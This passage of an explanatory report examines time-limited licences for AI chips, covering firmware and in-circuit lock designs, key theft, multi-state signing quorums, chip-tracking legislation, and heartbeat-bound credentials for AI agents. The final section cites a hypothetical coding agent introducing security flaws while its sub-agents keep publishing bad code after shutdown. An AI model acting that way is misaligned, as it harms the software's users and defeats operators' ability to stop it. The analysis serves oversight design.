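4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, a realistic speed for an AI chip, it lasts

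10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Petrie's meter counts cycles, so an owner who runs the chip at half the speed makes the licence last twice as long but gets no more work out of it. The meter also doesn't need a trustworthy clock. Resetting the clock would defeat an expiry date in Secure Boot, but it doesn't give the owner more cycles under Petrie's scheme.

A million chips running continuously would use up about 1.7 such licences a second. Since the regulator knows every chip's number, it can sign licences before anyone asks for them. It could keep its private key in a vault, take it out once a month and sign a few million licences in one session. Petrie suggests that the regulator decide who gets licences and the chip maker distribute them from its existing servers. An outage at the chip maker would then delay deliveries, but owners could still get their licences another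 way, such as by email.

The permanent record of used licences is harder to provide. Petrie suggests keeping it in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn once and never restore, and guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. At one fuse per licence, a chip that runs for five years on 6.8-day licences needs 268 fuses. If it has only 100, each licence has to last at least 18 days. The number of spare fuses could therefore limit how quickly a regulator can stop a chip that has already been sold.

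Restarts use up fuses too, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off and has to start a new one when the power returns. Because the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used, a licence numbered far too high could use up the whole counter and disable the chip permanently. The regulator could issue such a licence by mistake, or somebody with its key could do so on purpose. Allowing the number to rise by only a few steps at a time would prevent this.

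### Stored licences are both a reserve and a loophole

Petrie suggests letting the chip hold several licences, so that it doesn't have to stop each time one runs out. Suppose each lasts *T* days, and the regulator tops the chip up to *n* unused licences whenever it starts a new one. Just before the next delivery, the chip has *n* × *T* days left, so it can survive an outage of that length. Just after a delivery it has (*n* + 1) × *T* days, so that is how long a refused owner can keep running. These are the earlier formulas with *L* = (*n* + 1) × *T*, *R* = *T* and *G* = 0. For the 6.8-day licence they give:

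| Unused licences on the chip | Harmless outage (days) | Longest run after refusal (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 27 | 34 |
| 12 | 82 | 89 |

The largest training runs take weeks or months. Even with the delay in the first row, a regulator would have a slow way to halt one in an emergency. With the delay in the last row, the run might well finish before it could be stopped.

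The real delay could be longer, because the licences have no expiry date. An owner who expects a refusal can leave some chips switched off and save their licences for later, which Petrie calls stockpiling. The proposed remedy is to make each chip produce a signed report of the licences it has used, and send more only when the report shows that the earlier ones have been used. That limits the stock but doesn't recover licences already delivered. The regulator could invalidate them by sending a licence with a higher number and almost no allowance, but an owner who wanted to keep the chips running wouldn't load it.

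An expiry date on each licence would close the loophole, but it would require a trustworthy clock, which Petrie's design avoids. It would also limit the reserve to licences that had not expired.

### The 2025 design with thousands of locks

A firmware lock depends on a few security features in one part of the chip, and a well-equipped attacker might defeat them. In 2025 Petrie therefore proposed building thousands of locks into the circuits of new chips. Each *security block* would perform a simple task that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would check licences independently of the others. An attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the chip. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like the H100.

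The renewal works by challenge and answer:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, the *challenge*.
2. The chip collects the challenges from all its blocks, and the owner forwards them to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs each challenge and returns the results.
4. The block checks that the signature is genuine and matches its current challenge, then increases its allowance.
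5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its task.

The random challenge replaces the licence number. Each licence answers only one challenge, and the chance that a 128-bit challenge will ever repeat is negligible. The block therefore needs no permanent memory to record used licences, which removes the fuse shortage. But the issuer can't sign a licence until the block has generated the challenge, so the owner can't stock up on licences in advance.

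Any reserve has to be part of the allowance. An issuer could grant a week's worth of operations when the chip starts, then twice a day replace those it has used. A chip in constant use would then keep running through an outage of 6.5 days, and could run for up to seven days after a refusal.

A form of stockpiling is still possible because none of the rules Petrie lists caps the allowance. If the issuer sends half a day's worth of operations every half-day, an owner could leave the chip switched on but idle for a month and accumulate enough for a month of full use. This would be expensive, since idle AI chips earn nothing, and a power failure would erase the accumulated allowance. A limit on the counter would prevent this kind of stockpiling.

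So many blocks also give a chip more ways to stop by accident. If a chip needs all its blocks and one block in a million is faulty, about 0.1% of chips with 1,000 blocks will fail, and about 1% of those with 10,000. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to keep the risk low.

### Two billion licences a day

To show that challenges won't repeat, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, and two licences per block per day. The same assumptions give the issuer's workload:

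1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2,000,000,000 licences a day

That is about 23,000 a second, nearly 14,000 times as many as the firmware design requires for the same chips. For comparison, Let's Encrypt was issuing roughly ten million certificates a day in late 2025. A million chips is also a low figure, because NVIDIA alone now sells more than that in a year.

Making the signatures is the easy part, since an ordinary server can produce tens of thousands of them a second. The tamper-resistant devices where Petrie wants to keep the keys are generally slower, but a rack of them would probably be enough. A large technology company or a well-funded government agency could run such a service.

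Mozilla keeps its root key offline, but the issuer could not do the same with a key that signs 23,000 times a second. It would also want copies of the key in several data centres in case one failed. A person could not check each request either. People could decide which chips belong on an approved list, but a program would have to apply the list, and anyone who gained control of that program could license chips without seeing the key. DigiNotar's intruder worked in a similar way.

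The issuer also needs more capacity than the average suggests. If every chip restarts at about the same time, a billion blocks request licences, and an issuer that can sign 23,000 a second takes 12 hours to sign them all. Amazon's backlog of expired leases in October 2025 was a smaller version of this problem. Even a power failure at a single site with 100,000 chips would produce 100 million requests. An issuer with twice the capacity needed for the average load would take 72 minutes to clear them, because routine renewals would use half of that capacity.

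The issuer could sign a single fingerprint of a chip's 1,000 challenges, much as the operators of certificate logs sign a fingerprint of all their entries. This would reduce its load to 23 signatures a second. Each block would need extra circuitry to check that the fingerprint included its own challenge, and the issuer's key would still have to be online because the challenges would still be unpredictable.

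### A power cut during an outage

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, together with emergency routes such as satellite links or physical storage devices, in case the connection between the chips and the issuer breaks. This works while the chips have power. When a chip loses power, its blocks lose their allowances. When it restarts, they begin at zero with new challenges, which the licences the owner already has don't match. If the issuer is still unreachable, the chip doesn't run, regardless of how long its last licence was valid for.

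The next table compares the two designs during a long issuer outage. It assumes that when the outage begins, the 2024 chip has four unused licences of 6.8 days each and the 2025 chip has a seven-day allowance.

| Power supply during the outage | 2024 firmware design | 2025 security blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Never fails | Runs for 27 to 34 days | Runs for 7 days |
| Fails once, after a day | Runs for another 27 days | Stops at the power cut |
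| Fails once a day | Stops on day 5 | Stops on day 1 |

In the last row, the 2024 chip starts a new licence after each of the first four power cuts and has none left after the fifth.

Chips also restart for ordinary reasons, such as repairs and software updates. If each chip restarts at random about once every 30 days, roughly 18% of the fleet will have stopped six days into an issuer outage, even though every chip began with a week's allowance. Owners who knew about the outage could postpone planned restarts, but not restarts caused by faults. Thousands of chips work in step in a large training run, so losing a fifth of them would stop the run unless the owner had plenty of spares.

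An earthquake or a regional blackout could easily cause both failures by cutting off the chips, the network and the issuer together. A courier could deliver licences, but would first have to take the chips' challenges to the issuer. The challenges from 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would take up 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If the power failed again before the courier returned, the chips would have new challenges and the licences would not work.

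A second issuer in another region could grant licences when the first is down, but it would need a copy of the first issuer's key or its own key. A small battery could preserve the allowances, but it would have to power every block and would eventually wear out.

A block could also use a predictable challenge, which Petrie suggests because random number generators are hard to verify. Petrie's sketch combines the block's serial number with a count of the licences it has used, recorded in about 2,000 one-time fuses, enough for daily licences over five years. The issuer could sign such challenges in advance, which would let the owner store licences for use after a power cut but would also bring back stockpiling. Advance signing would work only if every block on the chip had a predictable challenge, but Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip so that no single flaw defeats them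 all. Another of those designs allows for about 100 licences in five years. A monthly schedule would use 60 of them, leaving 40 for restarts, or about one every six weeks.

A reduced mode, such as RAND's 1% of normal performance, would make an accidental stop less harmful. It might let an engineer save work and diagnose the fault, though not keep a busy service going. But it would also weaken an emergency halt, because a million chips at 1% have as much raw computing power as 10,000 at full speed.

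### Lost keys

In the firmware design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key. If the regulator loses its private key, it can generate a new key pair and ask the manufacturer to release firmware containing the new public key. Owners will want to install it to keep their chips working, and stored licences keep the chips running in the meantime. Existing licences remain valid after the update if the new firmware accepts both keys for a while.

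This repair depends on the manufacturer, which is therefore a second issuer. If the manufacturer has closed or lost its signing key, nobody can update the chips. Its key is also more powerful than the regulator's, because whoever has it can release firmware with no licence check. Petrie warns that someone could do this by stealing the key or with the help of an employee.

The 2025 design stores the public key in *mask ROM*, memory whose contents the factory builds into the circuit. Petrie chose this to prevent anyone from setting the wrong key, by accident or on purpose, but it also prevents anyone from setting a new one. If every copy of the matching private key is gone, each chip stops when its allowance runs out or when it next loses power, and no one can ever restart it. Besides the backups mentioned earlier, Petrie recommends tamper-resistant storage and strict control over who can enter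 the buildings.

Backups of the signing key reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a separate 1% chance of being stolen over the life of the chips. With one copy, both risks are 1%. With three, the chance of losing them all falls to one in a million, but the chance that somebody steals at least one rises to about 3%. Encrypting the backups helps only if the thief can't also get the password. Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to sign together, which eases this conflict but lets some of those parties block a renewal.

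A chain of keys like Firefox's would also protect against loss. The circuit would contain the public half of a root key. The issuer would keep the private half in a vault and use it to endorse a second key for daily signing. If the issuer lost the second key, it could use the root key to endorse another. The blocks would have to check two signatures instead of one, and the issuer would still have to protect the root key.

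### Stolen keys

In either design, a thief with the signing key can license any chip that accepts that key. The random challenge doesn't prevent this, because the thief can sign a new challenge as easily as the real issuer can. The issuer may not notice. With the firmware design, it could detect a forgery by checking the chips' signed reports for licence numbers it never issued, but smugglers wouldn't send in reports.

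If the regulator's signing key leaked, replacing it would restore control only over chips whose owners installed the new firmware. The manufacturer could release firmware with a new public key, and honest owners would install it because the regulator would sign their next licences with the matching private key. Web users likewise had good reason to accept the updates that rejected DigiNotar's keys, but the owner of a smuggled chip with a supply of forged licences would keep the old firmware so that they continued to work. Rollback protection wouldn't prevent this, since it only stops a chip from returning to old firmware after it has installed the new version.

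A chain of keys has the same weakness. If a signing key were stolen, the root key could endorse a new one, but a block with no clock and no contact with the issuer couldn't detect that the old endorsement had been withdrawn. The thief could keep attaching the old endorsement to forged licences.

Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5% of the chips instead of all of them. This helps only if the issuer keeps the keys apart, which DigiNotar failed to do. An issuer that has to sign 23,000 times a second would be tempted to put all 20 keys on the same servers. For the firmware design, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction such as two-thirds, so that one leaked key isn't enough.

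If a thief obtains a key built into the chips' circuits, the issuer can only wait for those chips to wear out or become obsolete. The manufacturer could put a new key in the next generation, but O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips have a working life of about three years. While the old chips remained in use, regulators would have to find unlicensed ones by inspection, as they would without any licensing scheme. Honest owners could carry on as before, but the issuer could no longer stop anyone with the stolen key from running the old chips, even in an emergency.

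## Who signs the chips' licences: vetoes, majorities and state power

Requiring several parties to sign each licence protects against a stolen key, but it lets some of them stop a chip by refusing to sign or being offline. If the signers are rival governments, the number of signatures required determines which of them can halt the others' computers.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose an AI chip accepts a licence only if *k* out of three signers have signed it. This requirement is the *quorum*. Each signer has a 1% chance of being unavailable when a renewal is due, and a separate 1% chance that an intruder controls its key. If the chip needs two signatures, an honest owner loses the use of it when two or three signers are unavailable. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is

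3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The chance that an intruder controls enough keys to forge a licence is the same. The table gives the results for all three quorums.

| Signatures required | Honest owner locked out | Intruder can forge a licence | Who can block a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% | All three together |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 0.0001% | Any one |

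With a single signer, the risks of forgery and obstruction would each be 1%, so a 2-of-3 quorum cuts each to about a thirtieth of that. If a renewal needs *k* of *n* signers, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. The numbers needed to approve and to block add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* to make forgery harder also makes obstruction easier.

These figures assume that the signers fail independently. If all three instead keep their keys in the same model of security device, and a flaw in it accounts for half of each signer's 1% risk of compromise, the risk of forgery with a 2-of-3 quorum rises from 0.03% to about 0.5%. Requiring the third signature hardly helps, because a thief who can exploit the flaw gets all three keys. Similarly, SoftBank's backup switches failed because they all ran the same software. Signers can reduce this risk by using equipment from different makers.

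Making signers politically independent is harder. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities decrypt them. To prevent abuse, the government split each chip's key between two agencies. Both belonged to the executive branch, so one president could give orders to both. Similarly, if two of three signing states are close allies, a 2-of-3 quorum lets them license or refuse any chip without the third.

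Refusals also tend to come at bad times. A state that is available 99% of the time over ten years could be unavailable for 36 days in a row, most likely during a war or a trade dispute. Sanctions have already made Adobe and Microsoft refuse customers in good standing. When a chip needs three signatures and receives two, the missing signature looks the same whether the third state has refused or its server is down.

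### Rules that expire after three months

The most detailed plan for sharing this power is a proposal for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. *Part II* of a three-part report on the idea (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two components that would be added to an AI chip. A guarantee processor would monitor the chip's computations and could stop them, and a secure enclosure could permanently disable the chip if somebody tampered with it. The processor could, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

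States would have to agree on these rules and update them as AI changed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, suggest the following procedure:

1. The factory gives each guarantee processor the public keys of a few *approvers*, probably major states or groups of states. All of them must sign each new version of the firmware, which contains the rules.
2. Each version has a limited lifetime, such as three months, which a clock on the device measures. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that states could fix bugs quickly.
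3. A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current version.
4. If a version expires with no replacement or extension, the device locks or falls back on a restrictive set of baseline rules.

Each version works like a licence that the approvers issue jointly and that is valid for about 90 days. If versions did not expire, a state could wait until its rivals had installed new rules, then keep the old ones and be the only one free to break the new ones.

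Expiry limits that advantage but doesn't remove it. If the approvers agreed on an urgent restriction the day after releasing a version, an owner who disliked it could keep the old rules for another 89 days. One-month lifetimes would shorten the wait, but the approvers would have to sign at least twelve times a year instead of four.

A larger group of approvers makes it harder for a few states to abuse the system, but it also slows agreement. Because every approver must sign, the rules can be no stricter than the least worried approver will accept. Small states could share one signature as a bloc.

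States could instead vote, with *k* votes out of *n* enough to pass new rules. A majority could then write rules that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or press a leading country to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block such rules, which would amount to a veto. (They put the number at *n* − *k*, but a state needs one more. If there are ten votes and seven are enough, withholding three still leaves seven.)

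### Deadlock and the state that frees its own chips

If every approver must agree and no extension is possible, a failed negotiation locks every flexHEG chip in the world. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the approvers might all want new rules but disagree about the details until the old ones expire.

An approver could also threaten to let the rules expire unless the others made concessions. Carrying out this threat would normally harm the approver too, because its own chips would also lock. A state with few AI chips would have less to lose. A state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips would lose nothing, because it could refuse to sign and shut down its rivals' computing while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie regard this last case as particularly dangerous.

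They use a simple model of two competing states to ask when cheating would pay. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race is worth *V*. Losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe that harms both sides. Let *q* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat would win if it didn't. Cheating doesn't pay if

*V* × (1 − *q*) × *w* < 1

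With *V* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as *w* is below 0.74. If everyone's chips are unlocked and the others detect cheating quickly, *w* might be 0.6, which makes the left side 0.81, so the agreement holds. If the cheat's rivals still have locked chips, *w* might be 0.9, which makes the left side 1.2, so cheating is worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on guesses about what governments want. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the limit on *w* falls to 0.56, little better than even odds. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, but most governments would presumably prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes racing somewhat more tempting than the model implies.

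Aarne and Petrie conclude that a *verification* agreement, in which chips prove what they have computed but nothing makes them stop, would probably be more stable. If one state cheated, the others could respond at once. The drawback is that everyone could also rush into forbidden kinds of training as soon as the agreement collapsed. Enforced rules would be better if a few hours of cheating could give one state a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie don't consider that especially plausible at present.

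### Extending the old rules

The power to extend a version's lifetime is meant to prevent deadlock. If an extension needs only a majority, no single state can lock every chip. But with three approvers, any two could together withhold the extension and make demands of the third.

Letting any one approver grant an extension would remove that threat but create another. If new evidence of danger persuaded all the approvers to sign stricter rules, one of them could still secretly sign an extension of the old version for some of its own data centres. The chips there would receive a genuine signature and could not detect that newer rules exist. Requiring more approvers to sign an extension makes this harder but makes hostage-taking easier.

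Even letting a majority extend the licences wouldn't fully deal with a state that had freed its own chips. The other states could keep their chips running, but only under the old rules, which the cheat no longer followed. The cheat could sign every extension and still veto every new version of the rules. The others couldn't release their own chips without changing the rules, and the veto would prevent that.

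Chips could help expose secret extensions by producing signed proof of which firmware version they had installed. The firmware would also have to prevent earlier versions from being reinstalled, or a state could show inspectors the new rules and then restore the old ones. But inspectors can get this proof only from chips they can query. A government could report that 10,000 chips had gone missing in transit while it used them in a hidden data centre.

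Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that would record everything it signs, number its signatures in order, and refuse to sign conflicting versions or extensions. They leave the details to further research. Another possibility is a public record like Certificate Transparency, where chips would accept an extension only if it came with signed timestamps from several logs. Other states could then see the extension, but the log operators would become additional issuers, and an outage at the logs could block a legitimate renewal.

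### Licences from any one state, and computing that always works

Rules that apply to every chip can't stop a particular chip that has gone missing. To do that, states would need a separate licence for each device, and whoever signed the licences could refuse an individual owner. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting this power by letting any one of several major states sign. A chip would then stop only if all of them refused to sign its licence.

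This is the 1-of-3 quorum in the table. It protects well against outages and against one government's sanctions, but it makes refusing a licence very difficult, because anyone who steals one key or has the help of one friendly government can get one. It might work against a terrorist group that every major state wanted to stop. It would be useless for enforcing American export controls against China if China were one of the signers.

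A *region lock* gives the issuer less discretion. The chip runs only if it can show that it is close enough to an approved server. Aarne and Petrie argue that the server's owner could decide where chips work without being able to discriminate between devices. That holds only if the operator can't recognise individual chips and ignore some of them.

The baseline rules would make any refusal less harmful. A device with no valid version could still run any program as part of a small cluster with slow network connections, which is roughly as much computing as criminals could get elsewhere. It could also keep running certain programs that the authorities had once approved, such as a finished AI model they had confirmed to be safe. A hospital could keep using that model during a diplomatic deadlock, whereas a chip slowed to 1% of normal speed would probably be useless to it.

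Nobody could withdraw an irrevocable approval if the model later proved dangerous. Better training methods might also make small clusters more dangerous than their designers expected. Aarne and Petrie warn that baseline rules would be very difficult to build into early flexHEGs, so the first versions might have to rely on extensions alone. They also doubt that a major state would accept being indefinitely unable to develop advanced AI, even with baseline rules in place.

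A more radical remedy is to remove the licences' expiry dates. No state could then pressure the others by threatening not to renew. Owners could choose whether to install each update, and would generally accept only those that gave them more freedom. But states could not add restrictions when they discovered a new danger, or force owners to repair a security flaw. This *ratchet* would therefore suit an agreement that started with very strict rules, perhaps after a serious accident, and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

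### The case for a veto

Some people may want any major power to be able to stop AI development. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, a company or country arguably shouldn't build it over the objections of countries that would share the risk. Aarne and Petrie present this as a possible justification for a veto, and add that weaker members could use the threat of a halt to obtain stronger safety measures or a fairer share of the benefits.

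A veto would do less damage if it covered only chips used for research and development. Chips that run finished AI systems in hospitals or power stations could operate permanently under baseline rules that prevented their use for research. A deadlock would then pause new development without switching off services that people already depended on.

A veto over renewal is much stronger than an ordinary veto. When one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution, existing arrangements usually continue, but a veto can end an arrangement that has an expiry date. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel's mandate ended on 30 April. The sanctions themselves had no expiry date, so they stayed in force. A state that objected to flexHEG rules could likewise end all development under them by vetoing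 renewal, without persuading anyone else.

Whether such a veto is desirable depends mostly on how dangerous further development would be. If the next generation of models might cause a catastrophe, even a badly motivated veto could be the safer outcome. If the danger is modest, a veto would let a country that was falling behind stop everyone else until it caught up. The safety argument for a veto also fails if a state can run its own chips without a licence, because its veto would then stop only its rivals.

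### The dispute over the H20

China has already questioned whether it can trust American chips. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and said American experts had revealed that the technology to track NVIDIA's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either function.

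NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. The Chinese government was encouraging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips at the time, and the inquiry may also have served that aim. Still, the suspicion had some basis, because a buyer can't easily inspect a modern chip and American researchers had publicly proposed chips that would stop working without a licence.

NVIDIA was partly responding to this dispute when it objected that kill switches create single points of failure. The company cited the Clipper chip as a warning. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

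The objection is strongest against a scheme with one signer, because whoever controls the key can license or refuse every chip. A 2-of-3 quorum removes that weakness if the signers are independent, but the chips still share a design. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a flaw in flexHEG software or firmware might let somebody take over a very large number of devices quickly, and additional signers would not prevent that.

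Supporters of location checks reply that the checks can't disable a chip. In a typical design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. If it responds to a server in Singapore that quickly, it can't be in Beijing or Shanghai. A slow or missing response proves much less, since the cause could be smuggling, a congested network or a power cut.

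The reply is right about a check that only reports a location, but the same check becomes a kill switch if the chip has to pass it to keep running. A firmware update might be enough to make that change, since Petrie's 2024 design would add licensing to existing chips that way. A Chinese buyer therefore has to trust both the chip as delivered and every later update that NVIDIA signs. Refusing updates would avoid that risk but leave security flaws unrepaired.

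FlexHEGs would need to overcome the same distrust. Aarne and Petrie propose open designs that experts from rival countries could examine or develop together. Failing that, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. Neither maker could then use a backdoor in its own processor to break the rules unnoticed. But either maker could presumably stop the device by making its own processor give a different output, which would give each bloc a veto over the device's use.

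Inspectors would also have to confirm that factories followed the agreed design. If they examined one device in every 1,000 at random, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 altered devices, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000. They could easily miss a small batch, and Aarne and Petrie note that compromising one device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

### The Chip Security Act in the 2026 defence bill

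Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, the milder American bill on tracking exported chips, in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the wtfvote.us tracking page *Chip Security Act*.

On 28 June, Huizenga (2026) offered a further version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It would let the Commerce Department choose how to check exported chips for diversion, whether by inspections, company statements or location signals, and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

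| Time after the act becomes law | What the Commerce Department would do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| Within 210 days | Report its recommendations to Congress |
| Within 270 days | Propose rules |
| Within one year | Issue final rules and require the mechanisms on exported chips |
| Within two years, then annually for three years | Assess possible improvements |
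| Within two years of completing that assessment | Decide whether to require the improvements |

The final rules could include a duty to notify Commerce when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Owners would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A missing confirmation would therefore lead to an investigation while the chip kept running. The March version made this duty compulsory.

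The text does not ban kill switches. According to Huizenga, nothing in the section may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts a device to certain places). The text leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers in place. It would give little reassurance to a foreign buyer worried about a future American government.

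The text doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks, or to cover chips inside the United States or those not meant for AI data centres. Commerce could also waive any requirement, after consulting other departments and notifying Congress, if it judged that the mechanisms unduly burdened American companies, conflicted with national security and left too many foreign chips outside the rules.

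Campaigners for stronger controls think the bill would act too slowly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the first deadline was 180 days in the May 2025 version and is now a year. Improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes. Rehman also objects that the bill describes inspections only as "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips beforehand.

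The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA staff had privately told him they could do it. NVIDIA did not respond to a request for confirmation. On 30 November the company announced that cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

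By July, the Senate's defence bill was expected to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills restricting sales to China (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). China's government condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Support in Congress grew in November after a spy scandal involving NVIDIA (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

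On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the chip measures in the defence bill. He had not signalled support for them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Congress was expected to release the combined text within days, and its wording could still differ from Huizenga's. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 NVIDIA, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have an earlier chip measure removed.

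## AI agents whose credentials expire

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It needs many separate permissions, and its operator can let each one lapse independently, whereas a licence for an AI chip controls everything the chip runs. Agents also pass permissions on to other agents, so the same agent often both holds and issues them.

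### What can expire

To use a service such as email, an agent usually presents an *access token*, a string of data that the service accepts in place of a password until the token expires. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes tokens that cover a single task and last five minutes by default. An agent with a longer task can renew its token, but only up to a limit.

An agent's right to use a particular tool can lapse separately from its other permissions. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which each agent has a mandate that sets out what it may do. Before a service issues a token, it checks that the mandate hasn't expired and covers the requested action. For some actions, it also requires a person's approval. An agent could therefore lose the right to make payments and still read email.

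An agent also needs a computer to run on and, usually, an account with the company that runs its language model. *Agent Authenticator* replaces permanent keys for cloud computers with short-lived ones. When these keys expire, a machine that is already running doesn't necessarily stop. Similarly, Amazon's running virtual machines kept running in October 2025 after the leases on their servers had lapsed.

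| What lapses | What the agent can no longer do | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Use one service | Its work with other services |
| Right to use a tool | Take one kind of action, such as making payments | Reading, planning and using other tools |
| Cloud credentials | Start new machines | Machines already running |
| Access to the language model | Decide on anything new | Jobs it has already scheduled |

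Operators sometimes need to end an agent's permission early. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists reasons including a finished task, a leaked credential and a change to the agent's model or instructions. It also distinguishes suspended agents from retired ones. An operator could mark an agent as suspended if it lost its credentials in an outage and should get them back.

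The word *heartbeat* means something different in OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents, where it is a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs doing. If the timer stops, the agent does less on its own initiative, but it keeps all its permissions and can still act when somebody sends it a message.

### Ending a sub-agent's access within 40 seconds

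*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) uses heartbeats to renew permission. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent sends out 50 sub-agents to repair a program, each with a token that lasts an hour. The operator discovers that the main agent is introducing security flaws and shuts it down, but the sub-agents can keep publishing bad code until their tokens expire.

In Deochake's design the main agent, or *parent*, is the issuer and the sub-agents are its children:

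1. The parent creates a key pair for each child, and a credential that ties the child to the parent's own heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds the parent signs a heartbeat that contains the number of the current ten-second period, and sends it to its children.
3. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with its latest heartbeat.
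4. The service checks both signatures and the tie between parent and child. It rejects any heartbeat more than three periods old.

To check a credential, the service needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it has stored in advance. It doesn't have to contact another server, so attackers can't block the check as they can with web certificates.

A heartbeat works for up to 40 seconds from the start of its period. In the earlier notation, *L* is 40 seconds, *R* is 10 and *G* is zero. A child can therefore keep working for up to 40 seconds after the operator shuts down its parent, and an outage shorter than 30 seconds does no harm. The longest delay Deochake measured with these settings was 39.2 seconds. With a heartbeat every two seconds, the longest delay was 7.8 seconds and the limit was eight.

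Deochake also tried the design, with a 20-second limit, on five agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. After the parent stopped, the agents made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. In both cases, the agents made about four calls a second. At that rate, the recommended 40-second limit would allow about 160 calls, and a one-hour token would allow about 14,000.

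The paper calls this a 90-fold improvement (3,600 seconds divided by 40). Compared with the Cloud Security Alliance's five-minute tokens, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

The delay doesn't grow when child agents create children of their own. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, shutting down the one at the top cut off all the others within 16 seconds, and the lowest level was no slower than the rest. A smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds, just over the eight-second limit, possibly because the test program made attempts at intervals and recorded the first that failed.

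A child agent that receives no heartbeats loses access, whether the operator has shut down its parent or the network has failed. Deochake calls a network failure "indistinguishable from revocation at the verifier", the service that checks the child's credentials. Occasional lost heartbeats cause few errors. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. But a 40-second interruption stops every child, which Deochake concedes is unacceptable for critical work.

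The paper offers three remedies and says they don't weaken safety. That is true of the first, which sends heartbeats by two independent routes. The second, a grace period, lengthens the stopping delay by its own length. The third gives children signed heartbeats for future periods. A child with ten minutes' worth can work through a ten-minute outage, but it can also work for ten minutes after its parent has stopped, unless the operator can reach the services and have them reject the parent's key.

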